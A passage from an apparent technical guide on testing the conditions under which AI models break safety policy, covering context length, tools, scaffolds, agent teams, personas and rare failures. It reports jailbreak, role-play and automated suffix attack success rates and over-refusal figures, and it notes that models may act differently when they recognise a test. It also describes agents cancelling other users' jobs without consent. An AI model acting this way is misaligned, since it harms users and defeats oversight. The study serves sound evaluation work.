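If behavior changes at some length *K*, the analyst can add a threshold term, *δ* · max(0, log₂(*N* / *K*)), which is zero up to *K* and changes the slope beyond it. Suppose the violation rate is 1% at 1,000 tokens and each doubling of length adds 0.1 to the log-odds of a violation. Without a threshold, this increase per doubling continues indefinitely, while with a threshold at 64,000 tokens, each doubling beyond that length could add 1.0 instead.

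| Length in tokens | No threshold | Threshold at 64,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 64,000 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 128,000 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| 256,000 | 2.2% | 12.0% |

Tests up to 64,000 tokens can't distinguish between the two versions. With a limit of 3%, an analyst who extended the straight line would include 256,000 tokens in the envelope, even though the true rate could be four times the limit.

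A spline, which joins several curves at chosen lengths, can fit more gradual changes without assuming one threshold, but it still needs tests on both sides of each join. Sterna and colleagues instead fitted S-shaped curves, which estimate when a change occurs and how steep it is. These curves explained at least 96% of the variance for the Claude 4.5 models but only 7% for Claude Opus 3, which switched back and forth.

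Extrapolating from the first few replies can also overestimate how often a model responds unsafely later in a conversation. In one of Salmani and Lewis's tests, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of unsafe responses rose from 10% at the first reply to 54% at the sixth and 72% at the 51st. A straight line through the first two rates on the log-odds scale predicts almost 100% at the 51st reply, or 95% if the line is drawn against the logarithm of the number of replies.

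The maximum length in an envelope should therefore not exceed the longest tested length at which the upper bound stayed within the limit. Those tests should use the same kind of content, request position and number of turns as the deployment. If the results change sharply between two tested lengths, as Grok's performance did between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, the maximum should stay at the shorter one until someone has tested the lengths in between.

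## Tools, scaffolds and teams of agents

Giving a model tools shifts the safety question from its answers to its actions. Without tools, a model can do harm only through what people do with its answers, but with them it can delete files, send payments or export patient records itself, and the damage may be complete before anyone reads the reply.

Testers have to decide whether to count the actions a model attempts or only those it completes. Cartagena and Teixeira counted attempts, checking each tool call before their enforcement software could block it. Blocking reduced leaks of personal data in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. A deployer needs to know whether a limit refers to attempts, which describe the model, or to completed actions, which describe the whole system. Checking calls one at a time misses harmful sequences in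 which every call is allowed.

### From conversation to action

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that access to tools can lead models to violate a policy they comply with in text-only tests. But switching from conversation to tools usually changes several things at once, including the instructions and the required form of the answer. Rodríguez and colleagues separated these changes by testing eight open models in stages on harmful tasks from AgentHarm, the benchmark used in the tests of padded contexts.

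The models first answered in ordinary conversation. Adding a system prompt that encouraged tool use but listed no tools had no consistent effect on refusals. The researchers then listed tools, including the ones each harmful task required, but asked for an answer in prose. Finally, they told the models to carry out the task with a tool call. The table shows refusal rates for five of the models.

| Model | Conversation | Tools listed, prose requested | Tool call requested |
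|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 72% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 89% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 87% | 78% |

Depending on the model, merely listing the tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop. The share was 35% to 88% when the system prompt still contained an instruction to make tool calls, which conflicted with the request for prose. The scoring method also changed at this stage, from a judge model that labeled the conversations to a program that looked for calls to the harmful tools. The program could miss harmful answers in prose, so the true effect of listing tools may be larger than reported. An envelope measured without tools therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that has tools but seldom needs them.

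The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally. The researchers calculated a harmfulness score from each model's activations, much as in the study of low-resource languages. Scores based on conversations separated harmful from harmless tool requests with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91. The main change was in the score at which models refused. In conversation, they refused even harmful requests with fairly low scores, but with tools they rarely refused until the score was much higher. In the low-resource languages, by contrast, the scores themselves were lower.

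The difference was largest for the lowest-scoring third of harmful requests, where refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools. A test of only blatantly harmful requests could therefore miss much of the effect of tools.

Refusals were also easier to break when the model had tools. The researchers ran an automated attack, which searches for text to add to a prompt, only on requests that a model refused both with and without tools. Within 40 search steps, the attack broke 92% of Qwen3-8B's refusals with tools and 25% without them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 100% and 0%. The two settings may need separate envelopes for attacks, even where refusal rates on ordinary requests are similar.

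The study can't show which stage of training caused the difference. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning where they could, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before acting.

### Four ways to run the same model

Deployers usually give a model tools through a scaffold, and the scaffold can affect behavior too. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras ran six models in four configurations. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The first configuration was a direct call to the model. In the second, called ReAct, the model could reason and use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad over several steps. In the third, a second copy of the model criticized the first copy's answer, which the first could then revise once. The fourth was map-reduce, the scaffold described earlier, which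 splits a question and sends each part to a separate "worker" call.

The four benchmarks covered social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and whether a model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench). Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analyzed 60,112. Most of the excluded responses came from the wrong version of Gemini.

Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose an analysis to suit the results. The October 2026 version of the paper lists the departures from the plan. For example, the first set of sycophancy questions tested factual knowledge about AI, so Gringras registered a replacement set in an addendum and kept the original questions as a control.

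The plan also included an equivalence test, which treats two configurations as equally safe only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lies within 2 percentage points of zero. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that they are equally safe, because the study may be too small to detect one.

Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when called directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and the critic passed the equivalence test, which had a margin of 2 points, although their small drops were statistically significant. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. A 2-point margin is reasonable for scores near 76% but too wide for an envelope that limits violations to 1%, because a rise in the violation rate from 0.5% to 2% could count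 as equivalent.

The averages combine gains on some benchmarks with losses on others. The next table shows the change from a direct call, in percentage points, for questions scored in both configurations.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Truthfulness | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Refusing correctly | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

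Only four of the 12 differences passed the equivalence test individually. Even a gain on one benchmark can hide a loss. Map-reduce improved the average on the refusal benchmark, where GPT-5.2's over-refusal rate fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's refusal rate for unsafe prompts also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

### The missing answer options

Much of the map-reduce loss occurred because the scaffold left out the answer options when it split up multiple-choice questions. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found option markers in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in no more than five of the inputs to any one worker. The final call received the full question, but it had to choose an option using answers from workers that hadn't received the options.

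On the bias benchmark, the correct answer to an ambiguous question is often that the passage doesn't contain enough information. DeepSeek chose a biased answer to such questions 2.7% of the time when called directly and 28.9% with map-reduce.

To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to every worker on 200 bias and truthfulness questions. Opus had answered 189 safely when called directly and 157 with map-reduce, and restoring the options raised the map-reduce count to 186. The change recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of Llama 4's smaller loss. Missing options therefore explain much of the drop, though part of the recovery may come from the restored prompts also telling workers to consider the options.

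Question format also matters without a scaffold that splits questions up. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, and found these rates of safe or correct answers:

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% |
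| General knowledge (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

On the safety tests, the format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points and changed which model looked best. In multiple-choice form, GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy 57.1% of the time and Opus 42.1%, but in open-ended form Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0%. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the experiment can't separate changes in behavior from differences in scoring.

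Scaffolds can also cause scoring errors by changing how a model writes. In a side test of ready-made agent frameworks, one of Gringras's scoring rules counted the pronoun "I" as a multiple-choice answer. One framework tended to answer in full sentences and another in single letters, so the error contributed to a 48-point gap between them. Fixing the rule reduced the gap to 15 points. Some of the main study's figures also changed between versions. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an account of an earlier version, Gringras reported a format gap of 16.2 points for bias, compared with 4.8 in October. The map-reduce loss of 7.3 points stayed the same.

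The instructions inside a scaffold can matter as much as its structure. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls at four but made the instructions to look for bias more forceful. Accuracy on the bias benchmark fell in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. The models more often answered that the passage didn't contain the answer, even when it did. Forceful instructions to look for misconceptions improved truthfulness in all six models. Rewriting a reviewer's prompt therefore changes the operating conditions, even if the scaffold's structure stays the same.

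### Small averages and large effects

The choice of scaffold can still matter even though it explained only 0.5% of the variance in Gringras's results. When each response is either safe or unsafe, most of the variance is between individual responses in the same condition. Suppose half of a model's responses come from direct calls with a violation rate of 0.5% and half from a scaffold with a rate of 5%. The scaffold makes violations ten times as common but explains only about 2% of the variance.

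Averaging over models makes the effect look even smaller, because gains in some models offset losses in others. Under map-reduce, Opus's rate of non-sycophantic answers fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. Llama 4's low starting rate left it much more room to improve than to get worse. DeepSeek and Mistral ended at 30.4% and 33.4%, so four of the five models tested finished close together despite starting far apart.

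Gringras also looked for a cause in the sub-questions. The sycophancy questions describe the user, and a model that splits one into sub-questions for workers sometimes includes the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus did so for 50.4% of questions and Llama 4 for 25.8%. When Opus included them, 18.7% of its final answers were non-sycophantic, compared with 46.0% when it left them out. Leaving out the user's views may therefore help a model that would normally agree with them. However, this analysis was exploratory, and the questions that led Opus to repeat those views may have been harder to begin with.

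Each model's composite score averages its results across all the benchmarks and scaffolds. The reliability coefficient of 0.251 estimates how much of the difference between models' scores would persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind. Its interval, from 0.000 to 0.879, is wide partly because the analysis had only five models. The largest source of variation was that models ranked differently on different benchmarks. Gringras projects a coefficient of 0.51 for a study with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, so even a much larger test might not produce a dependable single score.

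These results cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal, plus a small set of plainly unsafe prompts. The study didn't test whether scaffolds make models more willing to help with catastrophic misuse, such as building biological weapons.

### Teams that work on one task

A scaffold can also divide work among several agents that run for a long time and write to the same files. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. It used five Anthropic models, and every agent in a team ran on the same model.

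In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so treating only the 27 sepsis patients needed to reach 95% and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445. The researchers measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

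Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, built programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than those built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17, so a small gap on one task did not predict a small gap on the other.

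The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. In the sepsis task, team members often kept to their own modules. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. The researchers fitted a regression for the share of cases caught, then added these three behaviors to see how much of each difference the behaviors could account for. The table shows gains over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

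| Arrangement | Gain | Gain after accounting for the three behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviors accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage, which is good but imperfect evidence for the explanation. A model labeled the behaviors after being told how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels even though it was instructed to rely on quotations. In the recommender task, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

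The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The safety document listed requirements the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The document barely changed how often teams tested the program or found problems, and probably helped by making individual decisions more cautious. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy, although on the recommender it left Opus 4.6 teams 8 points behind a single agent. Review by other agents didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap in the sepsis task either.

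All these teams had eight coders and a manager, apart from those with added reviewers, so the division of roles can change the outcome even when the number of coders stays the same. It is less clear whether the number of agents can change the outcome on its own, because moving from one agent to nine also changed the roles. A tester should record the number of agents and the division of roles as separate covariates and, where possible, vary each while holding the other fixed.

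### Agents that work for different people

Agents may also share a resource while serving users with different goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single coordinator that served everyone. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four settings: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for merging code. Averaged over the scenarios, teams did worse than the coordinator in every setting, even when agents could message each other.

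With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value and the coordinator achieved 64%. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The larger teams had different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole drop.

Most of these outcomes measure how well the group did, and a good group result can hide bad conduct. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a tester who recorded only the group's score would have missed the problem or even rewarded it.

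Letting agents message each other directly didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams found a timely appointment for the urgent patient and rebooked the displaced one in 81.0% of cases without direct messaging, but only 69.5% with it. Both kinds of team could read shared patient notes. Telling the teams with messaging to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised their success rate to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

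The best remedy depended on what had gone wrong. Adding a lead agent improved the use of the computing budget, where no agent had been setting priorities. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference to group orders and bookings. The agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the relevant request, but in a third to a half of runs it hadn't yet read the message. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases, 45.5% succeeded without any change and 47.4% with a lead. Software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%.

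Mapping an envelope for teams also takes a lot of compute. Agents in the same run affect one another, so 30 runs with nine agents each provide at most 30 independent trials, not 270. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each combination of model and team about 30 times, which is enough to detect a gap of 35 points but not to show that a violation rate is below 1%. Running 74 of the shared-resource scenarios once each with Opus 5 teams took about 3.4 billion tokens. At that average, showing that the rate is below 1% in a single scenario would take 299 runs without a violation, or about 14 billion tokens.

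## Personas, system prompts and task domain

A model's behavior can change with the role it plays, the deployer's instructions, the information it has about the user and the subject of the task. These often change together. Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot. The system prompt gives the model the persona of a friendly pharmacist and an instruction not to recommend more than the dose on the label. A stored note that the customer has depression is information about the user, and the customer's question about combining two drugs sets the subject.

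If a tester compares this chatbot with the bare model, all four factors differ, so the tester can't tell which one mattered. A factorial test would vary them independently. The contrast between the ethical and neutral prompts in Lumen-bench showed that explicit safety instructions matter. The effects of the other three factors are harder to predict.

### No persona is safe or unsafe in itself

In the experiments by Park and colleagues described earlier, personality prompts made some attacks far more successful and others far less, while harmful requests without an attack never succeeded. Each rate comes from 50 requests. Even if the requests are independent, zero successes in 50 gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the true success rate, so the results without an attack don't show that the rate is below 1% for any persona.

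The same personality could have very different effects on different models. The table shows success rates for one of the three attacks on four of the seven models.

| Model | Default | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 88% | 84% | 76% | 80% | 72% | 72% |
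| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |

Conscientiousness was the worst persona for Llama-2-7B, made no difference to the larger Llama-2 model, and made the attack somewhat less successful on all five other models. A deployer therefore can't make a model safer just by picking a persona that worked well on other models.

Park and colleagues suggest reporting a stability score, equal to 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the attack's success rates across the six settings. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B look similar by default, but their stability scores are 0.88 and 0.62. The score should be reported with the success rates, because a model that fails every time also scores 1. Vicuna-7B had the highest score, 0.98, because the attack worked at least 94% of the time in every setting.

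The wording of a persona can also change whether it raises or lowers the success rate, so testing only one wording can mislead. For Llama-2-13B, the researchers had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each of the five personality prompts. The personalities kept the same order, and personality explained 74% of the variance in success rates among the paraphrases. But for all five, the average rate was higher for the paraphrases than for the original prompt. The original agreeable prompt lowered the success rate from 14% to 6%, while its paraphrases raised it to 18% on average.

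Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects when the researchers tried 15 role prompts that people share online on the same model. A philosophy tutor prompt raised the attack success rate from 14% to 64%, and a performance engineer prompt lowered it to 4%. There are too many possible roles to test them all fully, but the model's activations just before it answers may help testers choose which to prioritize. A classifier trained on activations from the personality prompts predicted which attacks would succeed under the role prompts with an AUC of 0.89. Its average score for each role was a rougher guide to that role's attack success rate, with a correlation of 0.61.

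All seven models are open, have 7 to 13 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. The attack in the table succeeded against five of them at least 88% of the time by default. The study shows that a persona can matter a great deal, but not how much it matters in current frontier models.

### When the sign of an interaction depends on the labels

Role-play attacks combine a persona with other framing. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested all eight combinations of a persona, a scenario and a set of closing instructions. They used four open models, 457 harmful requests and four versions of the role-play. On average, harmful compliance rose from about 14% with none of the three components to 83% with all of them.

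The components' effects depended on one another. Without a persona, the scenario and the instructions together raised harmful compliance by 35.0 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. With a persona, they raised it by 9.2 points less than the sum. Averaging over the persona would give an interaction of about 13 points and hide this difference.

However, both signs depend on how the analyst counts uncertain labels. About 16% of the dataset's labels (9,302 of 58,496) are marked uncertain. The researchers recalculated each effect under the worst cases, letting every uncertain label, and every response labeled as neither a refusal nor harmful compliance, count either way.

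| Effect on harmful compliance, in points | Estimate | 95% sampling interval | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the scenario to the instructions | +38.4 | 36.8 to 40.1 | +9.9 to +57.2 |
| Adding the instructions to the scenario | +53.7 | 51.9 to 55.4 | +17.9 to +66.1 |
| Adding the persona to both | +12.4 | 10.8 to 14.0 | −26.5 to +46.3 |
| Interaction without a persona | +35.0 | 32.9 to 37.0 | −10.2 to +64.4 |
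| Interaction with a persona | −9.2 | −11.4 to −6.9 | −76.3 to +53.5 |

The first two effects stay positive however the analyst counts the labels, but the other three could have either sign. The worst cases are extreme, since they require every error to favor the opposite conclusion, and they don't estimate how often the labels are wrong. Interactions are especially sensitive to labeling errors because each one combines the rates from four conditions. The sampling intervals are already narrow, so having people label a random sample of the doubtful responses in each condition would help much more than running more trials.

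### Drifting away from the assistant persona

A model can also leave its usual persona without any instruction to do so. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Assistant Axis*, using three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They told each model to play 275 characters, recorded its activations as it answered questions, and averaged the activations for each character. They subtracted the average over all characters from the average for the model's ordinary replies, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Reviewers and consultants lie toward the assistant end, and ghosts and bards toward the other.

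The researchers then had another model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models drifted only slightly when helping with coding and writing, but moved far from the assistant end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three models did this with each of three simulated users.

The model's position on the axis depended more on the latest message than on its previous position. That message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its last reply. Ordinary questions could therefore move a model back toward its usual behavior. In one conversation, Qwen3-32B was playing a criminal character and consistently gave unethical information. After several practical how-to questions, it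 refused the next harmful request in half of the samples.

Drift away from the assistant end is associated with harmful answers but is not itself a violation. Lu and colleagues started conversations in which models took on different characters, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. Distance from the assistant end correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), and models near that end very rarely gave any. The angel and demon characters were about equally far away, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

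The proposed remedy, activation capping, keeps the model from moving too far along the axis. At selected layers of the network, it replaces the activations *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where *v* is the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position on it and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If *v* has length 1, *τ* is 5 and the position is 2, the formula adds 3 units toward the assistant end. If the position is 7, it changes nothing. The researchers set *τ* near the position of a typical assistant reply and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

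Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign a harmful persona, without lowering performance on four tests of ability. But these attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the uncapped models, so a 60% cut would still leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. The researchers chose the settings by comparing results on these tests, so the reduction may be smaller on new prompts.

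A few case studies provide the evidence that capping prevents harm from drift itself. In one, an uncapped Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version identified the distress and suggested contact with other people. Both runs used the same user messages, although a real user would probably have responded differently to the better replies. Capping requires access to the model's activations, so a deployer who reaches the model only through a company's interface can't apply it.

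### What the model knows about the user

Many products store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested how one such fact affects eight models on 176 agent tasks from AgentHarm and their harmless counterparts. Each task appeared alone, after a short biography, or after the same biography with the added sentence "I have a mental health condition." The biography mentioned only a job as a project coordinator and some common hobbies.

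The table shows how often four of the models refused. Each cell gives the rates with no biography, with the biography, and with the biography and the disclosure.

| Model | Refusal of harmless tasks | Refusal of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% → 38.1% → 46.0% | 94.3% → 94.9% → 95.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% → 27.8% → 32.4% | 88.6% → 90.3% → 92.0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.6% → 0.6% → 0.0% | 47.7% → 56.8% → 61.9% |
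| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% → 0.0% → 1.1% | 35.2% → 38.1% → 43.2% |

The extra information barely changed how often Opus refused harmful tasks, which was already near the maximum, but it raised over-refusal by 18 points. The biography alone accounted for more than half of that increase. A tester who compared only the first and last conditions would have attributed the whole increase to the mental health disclosure.

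The effect of the disclosure sentence itself is uncertain. Adding it to the biography didn't significantly change any model's results on harmful or harmless tasks after Yildirim corrected for eight comparisons. But all eight models completed less of the harmless tasks with the disclosure, by 0.7 to 6.2 points, and a mixed-effects model that pooled them might detect a shared shift that the separate tests missed. The 176 tasks are variants of the 44 mentioned earlier, though, so they provide less independent evidence than the tests assume. In a small follow-up, disclosing a physical disability or a chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect.

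Any protection that user information gave was fragile. Under a simple jailbreak, DeepSeek refused no tasks in any of the three conditions. Gemini 3 Pro refused more often when the biography was present, but its score for completing harmful tasks also rose, from 22.8% to 28.0%. Both can rise because the judge counts a refusal at any point in a run, even if the model completes much of the task.

### Model, task, persona and wording compared

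In a study of over-refusal, *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) varied several of these covariates together, testing 16 open models on three tasks with 15 personas and nine wordings. Testing every combination on every text would have required too many model runs, so they drew random combinations of persona and wording for each text. The prompts asked how someone such as "a Muslim person" would label a text, so the persona describes a third person whose judgment the model has to predict, rather than the model or the user.

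The models refused 1.37% of requests to decide whether one sentence follows from another, 5.64% of requests to rate politeness, and 14.68% of requests to rate offensiveness. Refusal rates differed even more between models, with Llama-2-13B refusing 87% of the offensiveness requests and Qwen2.5-32B refusing none. Some of these refusals may be reasonable, since predicting how a Black person would rate a text can lead to stereotyping.

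The researchers ranked the four factors by how much the refusal rate typically changes once a factor's value is known. Model came first, followed by task, persona and wording. A logistic regression gave similar results. Rating offensiveness added 4.16 to the log-odds of refusal compared with judging whether one sentence follows from another. Relative to the reference persona, "Black" added 2.62, "White" 2.18 and "man" only 0.06. Because Qwen2.5-32B never refused, its coefficient of −19.34 is a result of separation and not a measured effect.

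Wording ranked last partly because it had opposite effects in different models. Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of offensiveness requests that allowed an open-ended answer, but averaged 17% across the three answer formats. If each format had an equal share of the requests, it must have refused almost none of those that demanded only a label. Llama-2-13B refused 74% of the open-ended requests but 87% overall, so it refused more often when it had to give a label. Wording can therefore still matter for a particular model despite its low overall rank.

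### Preferences that change with the task

Testers often check a result by paraphrasing the prompt. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) show in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that a result can stay the same across paraphrases and still change when the model is doing a different task. They asked five models to choose between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such context. The dataset contains more than 1.2 million choices.

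In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether choices differed between each pair of contexts, and found a significant difference in 37% of tests. They tested paraphrasing and sampling temperature, which controls randomness, only on Llama-3.3-70B. For that model, context had a significant effect in 37% of tests, paraphrasing in 10% and temperature in 5%, which is the rate chance alone would produce at the usual significance threshold. The paraphrasing figure is imprecise because it represents only 3 of 30 tests.

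The second experiment compared 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, money gained and changes to AI systems. The rankings were broadly similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

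In the second experiment, the condition without a context differed from the rest more than any context except the Reddit post, so it can't be treated as an average of the others. Safety tests often use prompts without a context, so they may be a poor guide to how a model behaves when it is used mainly to write articles or essays. But Trhlik and colleagues measured preferences, not refusals or violations, and didn't test legal, medical or research settings. Their results are a reason to test those settings separately, but they don't show how often a model would break its policy there.

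### Why domain is the hardest covariate

Tests by Cartagena and Teixeira and by the government institutes showed that violation rates vary by professional setting and type of harm. The domain with the highest violation rate can also depend on the other conditions. Chowdhury and colleagues took their requests from two widely used collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and the table shows harmful compliance for each collection.

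| Model | AdvBench, plain | HarmBench, plain | AdvBench, full role-play | HarmBench, full role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 27.8% | 90.1% | 69.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 14.5% | 85.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1% | 35.4% | 92.2% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0% | 25.0% | 97.3% | 86.0% |

In all four models, HarmBench produced more harmful compliance when the requests were plain, and AdvBench produced more under role-play. The two benchmarks differ in subject, wording and difficulty, so the table can't show which difference caused the reversal.

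Most comparisons between domains confound the effect of the domain with differences between prompts. A tester can translate a request into Hindi or put 50,000 tokens in front of it and still have the same request, but a request about drug synthesis has no exact equivalent in tax law. In mixed-effects terms, each prompt appears in every language but in only one domain, so differences between prompts cancel out in comparisons between languages but not between domains.

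This makes domain effects expensive to estimate. Suppose prompts vary as much as in the red-teaming study discussed earlier, with a standard deviation of 1.92 in log-odds. With 25 prompts in each of two domains, the difference between them has a standard error of

√(2 × 1.92² / 25) = 0.54

even if the tester repeats every prompt without limit. The 95% interval then runs from about a third of the estimated odds ratio to about three times it. With 100 prompts per domain, it still runs from about 0.6 to 1.7 times the estimate.

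Domains have no natural boundaries. A question about a patient's unpaid bill could count as medicine, finance or privacy, so two testers who use different categories will get different violation rates. The policy may also change with the domain. A question about the lethal dose of a drug is routine from a hospital pharmacist but alarming on a homework site, so the same answer could be correct in one deployment and a violation in the other.

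A tester can make the problem more manageable by recording the subject of the request separately from the job the model is doing. The tester can vary the job while keeping the request fixed, as Trhlik and colleagues did, so the job's effect takes much less work to estimate. Estimating the subject's effect requires many different prompts in each category, preferably written by people who work in the field, and human raters who know what the policy allows there.

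Choosing those prompts requires some idea of what users will ask. Park and colleagues don't specify which roles and instructions a test should include, and testers must also decide which subjects to cover. A deployer with an existing product can randomly sample its records, but rare subjects may hardly appear in the sample, and a new product has no records to sample.

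## When test results fail to predict deployment

A map can mislead even if the testers chose representative prompts and did the statistics correctly. Some failures are too rare to appear in a test. Attackers seek out conditions that ordinary users seldom meet, developers replace the model, and the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

### Failures too rare to observe

Suppose a model violates its policy once in a million responses. A test of 3,000 responses has a 0.3% chance of containing a violation, but a product that gives 10 million responses a day will produce about ten violations a day. By the rule of three, showing directly that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a violation in each condition.

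*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to forecast such failures from much smaller tests. It uses the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful behavior. Two prompts that both get refusals in a small test may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion. Testers can estimate this probability by sampling many responses to the prompt. For one specific harmful output, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

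Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the value that only one prompt in *n* reaches, so *Q*(1,000) is roughly the highest to expect among 1,000 prompts. The method assumes that, for large *n*,

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* · *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. The equation follows if −ln(−ln *p*), a rescaled elicitation probability, has a tail of the shape called Gumbel. The researchers estimated the constants by fitting a straight line to the ten highest rescaled values in the test.

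The table shows an invented example. The tester measured the first two rows and forecast the rest. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *Q* by two thirds.

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

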